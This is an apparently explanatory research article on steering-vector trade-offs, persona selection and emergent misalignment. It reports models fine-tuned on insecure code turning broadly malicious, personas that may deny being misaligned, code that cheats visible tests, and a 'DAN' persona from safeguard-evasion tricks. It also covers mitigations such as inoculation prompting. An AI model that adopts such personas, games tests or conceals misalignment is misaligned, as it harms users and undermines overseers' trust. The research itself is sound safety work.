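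### How benefits and costs grow with strength

Even a vector with no confound and no large overlap has a cost. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, worked out how that cost compares with the benefit as the steering coefficient α increases. Their main argument covers answers that are a single token. It relies on three assumptions:

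- Steering changes the activation in the last layer by an amount proportional to α. The length of the change is λα.
- For the target behaviour, this change separates good answers from bad ones. It raises the score of every good answer by at least Δλα more than that of any bad one.
- For unrelated questions, the change is random with respect to right and wrong answers.

A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. By the second assumption, steering therefore multiplies the odds of a good answer by at least exp(Δλα). Let b be the probability of a good answer minus that of a bad one, with b₀ its value before steering. Then

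b ≥ tanh(Δλα/2 + arctanh b₀)

The theorem as printed omits the division by 2 that appears in the proof. Tanh rises almost in a straight line near zero and levels off as it approaches 1, so the benefit at first grows in proportion to α. A model that almost always misbehaves starts on the flat lower part of the curve and needs stronger steering before its behaviour changes much.

For an unrelated question, steering raises the scores of some wrong answers relative to the right one and lowers those of others. In the simplest case, wrong answers with half of the total wrong probability gain kα, and the other half lose kα. The combined weight of the wrong answers is then multiplied by

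½(e^(kα) + e^(−kα)) = 1 + (kα)²/2 + …

The terms proportional to α cancel, leaving one proportional to α². If the model originally answered correctly with probability p₀, its new probability is roughly

p = p₀ / [p₀ + (1 − p₀)(1 + k²α²/2)]

The full theorem has the same form, with extra constants for uneven splits and unlikely tokens. In the following example, b₀ = 0, Δλ = 1, k = 0.4 and p₀ = 80%, values chosen for illustration:

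| Coefficient α | Behaviour score b | Loss of accuracy on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.3 points |
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.3 points |
| 2 | 0.76 | 5.1 points |
| 4 | 0.96 | 19.2 points |

Gentle steering raises the behaviour score more for each point of accuracy lost. Doubling α from 0.5 to 1 nearly doubles the gain in behaviour score and quadruples a very small loss of accuracy. When α doubles from 2 to 4, the score rises by only 0.20 and accuracy falls by another 14 points.

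The theorem sets only an upper limit on accuracy, so it shows that strong steering must do harm but doesn't rule out a larger loss at small coefficients. The case for gentle steering depends on the cancellation, which works only on average over many questions. On any single question, even weak steering may help or hurt the right answer in proportion to α.

Wolf and colleagues tested their predictions on Llama 2 13B. They steered the pretrained model to be harmless and less racist, and the chat model to be harmful and racist. In all four cases, a coefficient of 2.5 was enough to change b from negative to positive, while accuracy on exam questions in law, genetics and computer science fell fairly little. At very high coefficients, accuracy approached 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. The curves had the predicted shapes, but the constants matched less well. Fitting the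 behaviour curves gave values of Δλ between 0.5 and 3, while measuring the activations directly gave about 0.1 to 0.4.

A newer experiment found an almost perfect square. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports the KL divergence between the outputs of a steered and an unsteered model with 1.5 billion weights:

| Coefficient | Steering vector | Random vector of the same length |
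|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| 30 | 0.170 | 0.095 |
| 40 | 0.303 | 0.181 |

Doubling the coefficient from 10 to 20 quadrupled the divergence, and quadrupling it from 10 to 40 multiplied the divergence by 16. KL divergence is lowest when nothing changes, so for small changes it should grow this way with nearly any vector. The comparison with a random vector is more informative. The random vector produced more than half as much disturbance as the steering vector at every strength, so much of the disturbance seems to depend on the vector's length rather than its meaning.

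The model's score for recalling facts without a supporting text followed a similar course. It was 0.316 without steering and stayed between 0.312 and 0.324 at coefficients up to 25, then fell to 0.298 at 30 and 0.282 at 40. But in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, steering a model while it ran reduced hallucinations to their baseline level and also substantially lowered its MMLU score.

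### Why gentler steering doesn't remove entanglement

The quadratic cost is general damage to answers on questions unrelated to the vector, where steering doesn't consistently favour wrong answers. Questions from users who state a false belief may be different. If the warmth vector overlaps with agreement, it consistently raises the score of the user's wrong answer, so the effects don't cancel. The side effect then grows in proportion to α, as the benefit does.

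In the first example, adding 5t moved the activation 2 units towards agreement. Adding 0.5t would move it 0.2 units, which is still 40% of the movement towards warmth. Halving the coefficient cuts general damage to about a quarter, but it only halves the entangled side effect, and it halves the benefit too. Developers can therefore avoid much of the general damage by using a smaller coefficient, but this doesn't reduce the amount of agreement added per unit of warmth.

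The subspace experiments fit this. In two models, Sharma and colleagues removed between a tenth and all of the "deceptive" subspace. When they removed less of it, both the intended effect and the side effects shrank, but the largest side effect was always at least as large as the intended effect.

With the same reasoning, researchers can use the reversal test to estimate how much of a side effect is entanglement. For moderate coefficients,

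side effect ≈ aα + cα²

where a measures the link between the two behaviours and c the general damage. Reversing the vector changes the sign of the first term but not the second. Suppose a model agrees with false claims 20% of the time without steering, 29% at α = 2 and 15% at α = −2. Half the difference between 29 and 15 is 7 points, which is the part due to the link. Their average is 22, so general damage accounts for the other 2 points of the rise at α = 2. The calculation fails if the link works in only one direction or the steering is strong enough to make the text incoherent.

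### Right angles don't guarantee independence

Even two directions at right angles can interact, because the model's later layers are nonlinear. The geometric explanation so far is a simplification in which the rest of the model responds in proportion to changes.

One cause is normalisation. Models of this kind usually rescale an activation to a standard length before the next round of processing. In an invented two-number example, the activation is (3, 4), where the second number represents caution. Its length is 5, so rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). Adding the steering vector (5, 0), which is at right angles to caution, gives (8, 4), which rescales to (0.89, 0.45). Later layers therefore receive a little over half as much caution as before, even though the steering vector didn't change the second number.

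*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) includes a proof that, when vectors have a fixed length, the amounts along two perpendicular directions still depend on each other. If one direction takes up nearly all of the length, little is left for any other. Thresholds in later layers can also link directions. For example, a unit that activates only when two inputs together exceed some value may not respond to the second input until steering raises the first.

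Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that intervening on one direction can affect another at right angles to it. They then searched for refusal directions that stayed independent through the model's later layers, and found several. Independent control is therefore sometimes possible, but a cosine of zero isn't enough to establish it. For the same reason, a link between two behaviours that a model has learned from text can survive when developers subtract the overlap between their vectors.

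## Links between behaviours learned from text

Geometry can describe a link between two behaviours without explaining how the model learned it. One possible source is pretraining text, which includes many kind characters who never contradict anyone. If developers then train the model to be kind, it may start to write like these characters and avoid contradicting users.

### The persona selection model

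Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) name this idea and state it carefully in *The Persona Selection Model*, crediting earlier writers with the substance. They start from pretraining. To predict the next words of a story, a speech or a forum quarrel, a model has to represent what the people involved know, what they want and how they talk. In one of their examples, Linda wants a job recommendation from David, who secretly wants the same job. The pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the story by having David give her a lukewarm recommendation.

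A persona is a character, with a set of traits, that a model has learned to imitate. According to Marks and colleagues, a pretrained model already has a range of guesses about who "the Assistant" in a conversation might be, and each example in later training is evidence about which guess is right. For any example, they ask what sort of character would give that response to that request. Training on the example makes the Assistant more like that character, including in ways the example didn't show.

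As a formula, this is Bayes' rule:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(response 1 | character) × P(response 2 | character) × …

Suppose a model has three guesses about the Assistant, and developers train it on code with security flaws the user didn't ask for.

| | Honest and competent | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance that this character writes flawed code | 1% | 20% | 40% |
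| Probability after 1 flawed example | 66% | 20% | 14% |
| Probability after 3 | 0.2% | 27% | 73% |
| Probability after 10 | almost 0 | 0.3% | 99.7% |

After ten examples, the model writes the Assistant as someone who would harm people, even though none of the examples mentions doing so. If the user had asked for flawed code, for example for a lesson on security, all three characters might have written it equally often, and the probabilities would not have changed.

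Real training only roughly matches this calculation. Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't support the strict version, in which fine-tuning only reweights what pretraining taught. But the rough version can also be used to predict the effects of training wanted behaviours. For example, a model can keep its system prompt confidential by declining to share it or by pretending not to know its contents. Pretending is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect that training a model to do it would produce an Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere.

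### Insecure code and broad malice

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment much like the one in the table. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no comment about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious responses on subjects unrelated to code. On eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its responses were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. These included claims that AI should enslave humans and praise for Nazi ideology. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned responses was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

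The experiment shows that training a model on one narrow habit, writing insecure code, can change its behaviour in areas the examples never mention. The controls suggest that this happens through a change in the model's character. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly requested it. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the intention the training responses seem to reveal. Because insecure code is itself unwanted, the experiment can't show that strengthening a good trait also strengthens a bad one.

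A general tendency to comply doesn't explain the results either. Models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests did so but didn't become broadly malicious, and the insecure-code models mostly kept refusing such requests.

The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B before any assistant training, as expected if the link came from pretraining text. This comparison is less precise, because the pretrained model answered every question with code and the researchers had to embed them in a web application. Some answers, such as a script that displays an invitation to join a cult, could count as either insecure code or malice.

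The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers more often when asked to write them as Python strings. This does not fit easily with the simple account that fine-tuning gives a model a villainous character, since such a character should behave equally badly in any format. Marks and colleagues can explain the result because in their account the context helps select among a range of possible Assistants, and a coding format may bring back the one from the coding examples. This flexibility also makes their theory harder to test than a more restrictive one.

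### Looking for the persona inside the model

If fine-tuning selects a character that the model had already learned, researchers should be able to find that character's representation and see it become more active. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such representations in GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, each with its own direction. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activation had increased most, and steered the model with each one.

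The feature that most strongly controls misalignment responds, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters. The researchers named it "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Many of the other strong features were related to sarcasm or fiction.

Reinforcement learning gave similar results. When rewarded for bad advice, OpenAI's model o3-mini sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy persona" or DAN, a character from a well-known trick for getting round safeguards. A reward contains far less information than a set of example responses, so the model probably already had some representation of broad misbehaviour, which made it easy to reach. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of it from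 the insecure-code model, and training on a similar amount of correct health advice left a misalignment rate of only 0.5%.

However, these features produce different kinds of misbehaviour, so they don't represent a single evil character. Steering with the "toxic persona" feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by any single feature.

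Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models. As a control, they steered three of the models with features picked at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most. On average, these features produced coherent misalignment in at most 0.2% of responses, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features chosen for their meaning, so general damage from steering can't account for the effect. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature for a "harmful assistant" character produced a rate of 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning.

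The researchers also tried to trace the features back to text. Among a million web pages, the ones that activated the features most included descriptions of villains on fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on such pages, lightly edited into responses, never produced more than 4.6% misalignment, and in that case 32% of the model's responses were incoherent. A larger effect might be expected if such pages had taught the model its bad characters. But Gemma 3 27B reached 10.4% misalignment, with few incoherent responses, when it was fine-tuned on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the same pages as inspiration. Questions and answers inspired by random pages produced only 4.0%.

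The form of the training text therefore matters as well as its subject. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of teaching a new one. A villainous response to a user's question is evidence about the Assistant's character in a way that a fan page about a villain is not. However, they couldn't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effect of using text written by a model, and nobody outside the developers knows whether these pages were in the models' pretraining data.

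### Results that fit a single persona badly

A model fine-tuned into harmful behaviour does not always describe itself as misaligned. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six narrow datasets and asked each version whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted it better. The versions trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice or bad medical advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time, but they were hardly safer. The one trained on bad security advice gave at least one harmful response in ten attempts to 97% of the test questions.

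The split appeared in self-recognition as well as self-description. When the insecure-code model had to pick its own response from a pair, it recognised its harmless responses 97% of the time but its harmful ones only 14% of the time. In a preliminary analysis, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles in every model.

Weckauff and colleagues conclude that different datasets produce different versions of the misaligned persona. Some of these personas may also lie about being misaligned, as a character who inserts flaws into code without comment plausibly could. But an account that allows for such lying is compatible with a model either admitting or denying that it is misaligned, so it doesn't predict which the model will do.

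Other explanations don't assume that training selects a character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning erodes a model's ability to tell characters apart. It reports that fine-tuned models gave more extreme and less consistent ratings when they filled in questionnaires in character. It also reports that in the fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, characters differed along fewer dimensions than in the original model or a control trained on harmless data. Minegishi and colleagues explain emergent misalignment through superposition. In their account, training that strengthens features that happen to lie close to toxic ones strengthens the toxic ones too.

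Some of the evidence for personas is also weaker than it sounds. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) criticises one persona account for relying on the finding that activations moved along persona vectors during training, without steering or removing anything to test whether the movement mattered. The experiments with sparse autoencoders don't have this problem, but they do use the usual test, in which an AI judge scores answers to a handful of open questions using fixed cut-offs. Gupta and colleagues have criticised this test as unrealistic and sensitive to how it is set up.

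Marks and colleagues allow for much of this. They don't claim that the Assistant is one consistent character, that a model always stays in character, or that a developer who knew the character would know everything about the model's behaviour. In one of their scenarios, developers train a model to keep users engaged, and it learns to switch to whichever persona holds a given user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters did. If flattery holds attention, such a model could flatter more even if no character in its training text linked flattery to anything else.

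They also expect that more training after pretraining could make the account less accurate, since a model would have more opportunity to learn behaviour that no character in the pretraining text had. They hadn't noticed this during 2025, when developers increased that training considerably.

### Creating a link with invented characters

In all of these experiments the link was already in the model, and nobody could say which texts had put it there. A better test is to write the texts. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm and colleagues invented three characters, each with a pair of traits that people wouldn't normally connect:

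| Character | First trait | Second trait |
|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Likes owls best | Likes acacia trees best |
| Quanquer | Is fascinated by quantum mechanics and quantum computing | Wants to conquer humanity |
| Ducky | Explains science like a rubber duck | Urges people to give up their human friends |

Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 1,000 documents about each character, in styles including encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. The researchers mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary educational web text and trained the model to predict the next token, as in pretraining. In a second stage, they trained it on 1,000 questions and answers that displayed only the first trait. For Ducky, these were basic science questions answered in the voice of a rubber duck, with no mention of friendship.

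After both stages, the second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, depending on the character and the model (Qwen3.5-9B or gpt-oss-20b). It never appeared after either stage alone. One model was trained on text about Ducky, then on science explanations in a duck's voice. It told users who were having trouble with a friend to let the friendship go. A developer would have found nothing wrong with the science explanations, or with the model before it was trained on them.

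To test whether any further training would have brought out the second trait, the researchers replaced the first trait with a similar one that the documents didn't describe, and kept the same kinds of question. Qwen learned to prefer cats or eagles instead of owls, to be fascinated by AI or chemistry, or to explain science like Mickey Mouse or a schoolteacher. It learned each of these perfectly, but the second trait appeared in only 0% to 10% of responses, compared with 49% to 93% after training on the trait from the documents. The highest rates among the replacement traits, 9% and 10%, came from eagles and chemistry.

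This test is weaker than it looks for Acaciawl, because the instructions for writing the documents included a rule that anyone who prefers an animal other than the owl also prefers a tree other than the acacia. A model that learned the rule would avoid acacias after training on eagles, so some of the selectivity came from the documents. The instructions for Quanquer and Ducky had no such rule.

The documents in the experiment state the links outright. They describe a love of owls and acacias as the mark of an Acaciawl, and they say that Quanquer studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity. Novels rarely state a link such as the one between kindness and avoiding disagreement. A model has to learn it from many separate scenes, including plenty of counterexamples in which people are blunt but kind. The experiment doesn't test whether links form as readily that way.

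### Chains and one-way links

A model can also combine links learned from separate documents. For each character, the researchers added 1,000 documents that connected the second trait to a third without mentioning the first. Ducky's documents described an assistant that wants the user to itself and so recommends Johnnie Walker whisky as a birthday present for school classmates, hoping to cause trouble between friends. After training on rubber-duck science answers alone, Qwen recommended the whisky in 64% of responses. The corresponding figures were 71% for Quanquer, whose third trait was wanting a giant solar-power structure built around the star Polaris, and 100% for Acaciawl, whose third trait was a favourite city.

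An AI judge checked all 8,098 documents in the three collections and found none that gave the first and third traits to the same character. A developer searching the training data for texts that connect talking ducks with whisky would therefore find nothing to remove.

Reversing the order of training gave mixed results. Training Qwen to love acacias made it express a love of owls in 100% of responses, and training it to want to conquer humanity made it express the interest in quantum physics in 97%. But training it to discourage friendships never made it talk like a rubber duck. Hahm and colleagues point out that the training responses discouraged friendship in ordinary, serious prose, which may have made the model less likely to use the duck's voice. This fits the idea that examples are evidence about a character, since a thousand serious responses are good evidence that the speaker isn't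 Ducky. However, this explanation was proposed after the result, and the experiment didn't test it separately.

### Links that survive removing the overlap

Fine-tuning wasn't necessary to bring out the second trait. Once Qwen had trained on the documents, a system prompt that asked for the first trait was enough, and so was a steering vector:

| Method used to bring out the first trait | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
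|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, average of three wordings | 56% | 47% | 45% |
| Steering vector, best setting | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| Steering vector without the overlap, best setting | 70% | 80% | 60% |

The figures show how often the second trait appeared. In the original Qwen, without the documents, neither the prompts nor steering ever produced it.

The last row tests whether overlapping vectors explain the link. At every layer, the researchers took the vector for the first trait, v, and subtracted the part of it that points along the vector for the second trait, u:

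v′ = v − (v · u / ‖u‖²) u

The new vector is at right angles to u. It still produced the first trait in every response at its best setting, and the second trait appeared about as often as before. Linear overlap between the two vectors therefore can't be the whole cause.

The sizes of these effects are much less certain than their existence. Each steering figure is the highest from a search over 32 layers and several coefficients. Each setting had only ten responses, so the rise from 60% to 70% for Acaciawl reflects a single response. Picking the highest of many small samples also exaggerates the effect. But the same search would have exaggerated any effect in the original Qwen too, and there the rate stayed at zero throughout.

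One possible mechanism is that v combines playful wording, a little direct discouragement of friendship, and something like an identity signal, a pattern that marks the speaker as Ducky. Subtracting the discouragement would leave that pattern in place, and later layers could use it to retrieve the rest of what the documents taught about Ducky. Alternatively, u may have been incomplete, so the subtraction missed other directions that discourage friendship. Hahm and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

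### Unlearning the second trait first

The researchers could also prevent the second trait from appearing. Between the documents and the fine-tuning, they applied negative preference optimisation, a training method that lowers the probability of chosen responses. It minimises

loss = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log(π / π_ref))

where π is the model's current probability for an unwanted response, π_ref is the probability before unlearning began, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how sharply the method responds to changes in probability. As π falls far below π_ref, the push weakens, which helps to keep the method from damaging the model indefinitely.

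For Ducky, the unwanted responses were 1,000 replies telling users to abandon their friends. After only 50 training updates on these replies and then the usual science training, the model explained science like a duck in 100% of responses and discouraged friendship in none. The results for the other two characters were nearly identical.

To collect those replies, the researchers had to know that friendship was the problem. A developer about to train a model on cheerful science answers has no reason to suspect cheerfulness, and can't make the model unlearn every bad behaviour that some document might have linked to it. Hahm and colleagues therefore present the result as a proof of principle. Prompting may be more useful in practice, because developers can ask the model to adopt the planned trait and run a wide range of tests for links before training. In these experiments, this method would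 have exposed all three links, although the rate for Quanquer ranged from 21% to 62% depending on the wording of the prompt.

The unlearning experiment doesn't show whether the link between the two traits was gone. The model might still have associated them but lost the ability to express one. Testing a third trait after unlearning the second would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the chain from the first trait to the third still worked, that would mean the association had survived.

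The experiments also provide little evidence about how strong natural links are. The models were small, with 9 and 20 billion weights. Each behaviour had only ten test questions, and sampling ten responses to each doesn't make the questions more varied. The biggest limitation is that the invented characters took up half of the text in the first stage, whereas any one association in real pretraining data appears among trillions of tokens about everything else. The experiments do show that ordinary next-token training on documents can create a link without a faulty reward or a flaw in the later examples.

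### Using documents to choose what comes along

Developers can try to use the same process to their advantage, with documents that describe a better character than Ducky. Li, Wichers and colleagues proposed model spec midtraining in 2026. Before the usual fine-tuning, the model trains on documents that describe how it is meant to behave. Hahm and colleagues report that such documents can help the later fine-tuning to generalise as intended.

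Marks and colleagues make a similar recommendation for a different reason. They would add stories about AIs that behave admirably, as Anthropic has already done in some of its training. A model learns early in assistant training that the Assistant is an AI, and many of the AIs in its pretraining text are villains such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model gave its goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026) in which extra pretraining text about well-behaved AIs produced a better-behaved assistant, and extra text about badly behaved AIs produced a worse one.

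To test whether documents can weaken the link between warmth and agreeing with false beliefs, researchers could train one model on documents about an assistant that is both kind and candid. A control model would read about a kind assistant, with no mention of candour, and both models would then get the usual warmth training. If the first model agreed with fewer false beliefs than the control at the same level of warmth, the documents would have weakened the link. They might fail to do so, because they wouldn't erase what the model had already learned from a much larger body of text about warm characters who avoid disagreeing with people.

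The chaining result is also a reason to read such documents carefully. If they describe the candid assistant as trusting its own judgement over its developers' instructions, training for warmth could strengthen that tendency too.

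## Training methods that try to keep only the wanted trait

Training on documents about a better character changes what a model has learned before fine-tuning begins. Developers can also change the fine-tuning itself so that the model learns the wanted trait from the examples without the unwanted one. Researchers call this selective generalisation. It is hard when nearly every response shows both traits, because deleting the examples with the unwanted trait would also delete most examples of the wanted one.

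Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, built a toy version of this problem. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. After fine-tuning on these, GPT-4.1 used Spanish and capitals for ordinary questions too. If the developers wanted only the capitals, nothing in the data would indicate which habit to keep, since no example shows English in capitals.

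### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting puts the missing information into the prompt:

1. Write a short instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You always speak in Spanish."
2. Add it to every training example, and leave the responses as they are.
3. Fine-tune as usual.
4. Leave the instruction out when the model is in use.

After training with an instruction to answer in Spanish, GPT-4.1 answered in English and still often used capitals. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost none. In a repeat with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the result depended on the system prompt used in the test. The model trained with the Spanish instruction gave capitalised English responses 35% of the time with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and 75% of the time when the researchers added "Be concise".

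Tan and colleagues also tried the method on emergent misalignment, the broad malice that can follow from training on insecure code. They put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example. The trained models still wrote insecure code, but the malice almost disappeared. The same sentence worked on examples of cheating at tasks. It also worked on a dataset of odd but harmless tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, that otherwise makes models misaligned.

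In the original insecure-code experiment, models stayed harmless if the user in the training examples had asked for flawed code for a lesson, possibly because the request worked as an inoculation prompt. In support of this, Tan and colleagues found that models trained on such requests occasionally turned malicious when the system prompt mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class.

In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four settings. In one, they trained Qwen-2-7B on solutions to programming problems that all cheated by returning the exact value a visible test expected. The four inoculation prompts asked for this cheating, for example by telling the model to write code that passes the visible test and breaks on anything else. With two of the prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training, even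 though every training solution cheated. It had presumably learned the format and syntax without learning to cheat.

Another dataset paired every restaurant review that mentioned ambiance with a high score. A prompt stating this pattern prevented most of the accuracy loss that the false pattern would otherwise have caused. Prompts about irrelevant things, such as shoe size, did much worse.

### Why it might work

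Training changes a model most where the model currently gives the example a low probability. For a single choice between options, the SFT loss pushes up the score of the example's option with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the model's current probability for that option. Suppose the training responses are in Spanish and in capitals, and the model would begin a response in Spanish 1% of the time by default and 98% of the time when told to. The push towards Spanish is then 0.99 without the instruction and 0.02 with it. If the probability of capitals is 1% either way, the push towards them stays at 0.99. Training with the instruction therefore teaches the model to write in capitals and almost nothing about Spanish.

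Tan and colleagues tested this by changing the prompts. For insecure code, a prompt describing the hidden errors worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention them did not. They also taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish. As an inoculation prompt, "You are Bob" then worked about as well as plainly asking for Spanish. A matching prompt about "Alice", who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

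Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, and compared that with how well the prompt inoculated the model against that behaviour. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. The fifth case is harder for the theory to explain. None of the prompts made the original Qwen-2-7B cheat, since that model hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, but using them in training still reduced cheating. The model may have learned to follow them early in the fine-tuning.

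Models can pick up a preference for owls from lists of numbers written by an owl-loving model. A prompt about hating owls blocked the preference, but one about loving birds did not, so the word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the meaning of the prompt.

### When the wanted trait suffers too

Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its learning of capitals, and Tan and colleagues could not say why. Wichers and colleagues offer a formula that predicts when this should happen:

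change in a trait = k × (its level in the training responses − its level under the inoculation prompt before training)

The change is what a user would see with an ordinary prompt, and k is the share of the learning that carries over from one prompt to the other. Estimates of k in GPT-4.1 mini, across 32 combinations of trait, data and prompt, were close to 1, though somewhat lower for large changes.

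The following numbers are invented. They describe warm training responses that also contain some false agreement, and a prompt that asks for false agreement but makes the model warmer too:

| | Warmth (0–100) | Agreement with false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary prompt | 40 | 20% |
| Original model, inoculation prompt | 60 | 35% |
| Training responses | 80 | 35% |
| After inoculated training, ordinary prompt | 60 | 20% |

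With k = 1, false agreement doesn't rise, because the prompt had already brought it to the level in the data. But warmth rises by only 20 points, half as much as with ordinary training. If the prompt brought out 50% false agreement, training would have to reduce it, and false agreement under an ordinary prompt would actually fall, to 5%.

In one experiment, GPT-4.1 mini was trained on playful, brief responses, and inoculating against brevity left almost all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. In another, the training responses were empathetic and playful, and inoculating against playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy. Playful responses tend to be empathetic, so the inoculation prompt had elicited both traits.

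The formula may also explain why the habit of mentioning goblins spread to all of ChatGPT, although the reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt. That prompt asked for playfulness but not for goblins, so the model still had to learn the habit in training, and with k near 1 the habit would spread to other prompts. Training under a special prompt confines a habit to that prompt only if the prompt already brings it out.

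### Supplying or removing the trait inside the model

A steering vector can replace the prompt. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) proposed preventative steering, in which developers steer the model with the vector for the *unwanted* trait during fine-tuning.

Suppose the training responses show 3 units of agreement and the model produces 1. If the vector adds the other 2, the weights don't need to change, and the model returns to 1 once developers remove the vector. But an entangled vector carries the same risk as an entangled prompt. If the vector also adds warmth, the weights will learn less warmth.

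Casademunt and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach with concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). Developers remove the unwanted concept's subspace from the activations while the model trains, using the same kind of projection as in the experiments on refusal subspaces. The projection also applies when training works backwards through the network to compute its corrections, so training doesn't push earlier layers to write anything along those directions. Developers remove the projection after training.

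To find the subspace, researchers compare activations before and after fine-tuning, extract the main directions of change, and have a person or another model read the texts that activate each direction most. They include only the directions that match the unwanted concept. Training can still use any direction they miss. In the experiments with invented characters, removing the overlap between two traits' vectors did not break the link between the traits, so a concept can probably remain after a few directions are removed.

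### Inoculation adapters

A prompt works only if the model already can and will follow it. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the prompt with a LoRA adapter. They first train this adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone, which can come from an unrelated dataset. They then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the mixed data. After training, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

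They tested three versions. The plain version runs the frozen adapter at full strength. The gated version learns, token by token, how far to turn it down. The complementary version also turns the new adapter down wherever the frozen one is up, so that the two together add

Bᵤ(g ⊙ Aᵤx) + B((1 − g) ⊙ Ax)

to a layer's output. Here x is the layer's input, Aᵤ and Bᵤ are the frozen matrices for the unwanted trait, and g is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the adapters' internal values one by one.

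The comparison covered nine pairs of traits and models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Riché and colleagues scored each wanted trait from 0 (the original model) to 1 (training on clean data), and each unwanted trait from 0 (the original model) to 1 (ordinary training on the mixed data). On average:

- The plain adapter suppressed the unwanted trait most, but kept less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did.
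- The gated adapter kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering, with less of the unwanted one.
- The complementary adapter kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary training, and suppressed the unwanted one about as well as preventative steering.
- CAFT did worse than these methods. So did a KL penalty that held the model close to its original behaviour on neutral text.

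The averages have wide margins of error, and Riché and colleagues accept that the size of the adapters' advantage is uncertain. They gave the competing methods some help by picking the best of three prompts or vectors for each of the four emergent-misalignment pairs. But they chose three of the nine pairs because prompts could not bring out the unwanted trait, a choice that was bound to hurt inoculation prompting's results.

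The adapters are most clearly useful for those three pairs. In one, Llama-3.1-70B was trained on 50,000 French responses, all written in a letter-shifting cipher. The model couldn't use the cipher on request, so a prompt didn't help. With an adapter already trained on the cipher, the model learned to answer in ordinary French, even though the training responses contained none, and didn't reliably learn the cipher. In another pair, the unwanted trait was sycophancy in a pretrained model that followed instructions poorly. Only the three adapters reduced the sycophancy, and only partly.

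Two controls support the explanation that the adapter works by supplying the trait. A random adapter of the same size had no effect. An adapter for an unrelated trait had a small effect, but it also lowered the wanted trait, perhaps because the new adapter had learned to rely on the other adapter being present.

### Traits that return unasked

A serious problem for inoculation prompting is that the unwanted trait may look suppressed only because the test prompt differs from the training prompt. Riché and colleagues searched for prompts that bring the trait back without asking for it. After inoculation prompting, it reappeared under prompts that shared a keyword with the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure or touched on the same subject. Even a prompt that negated the trait, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", could bring it out.

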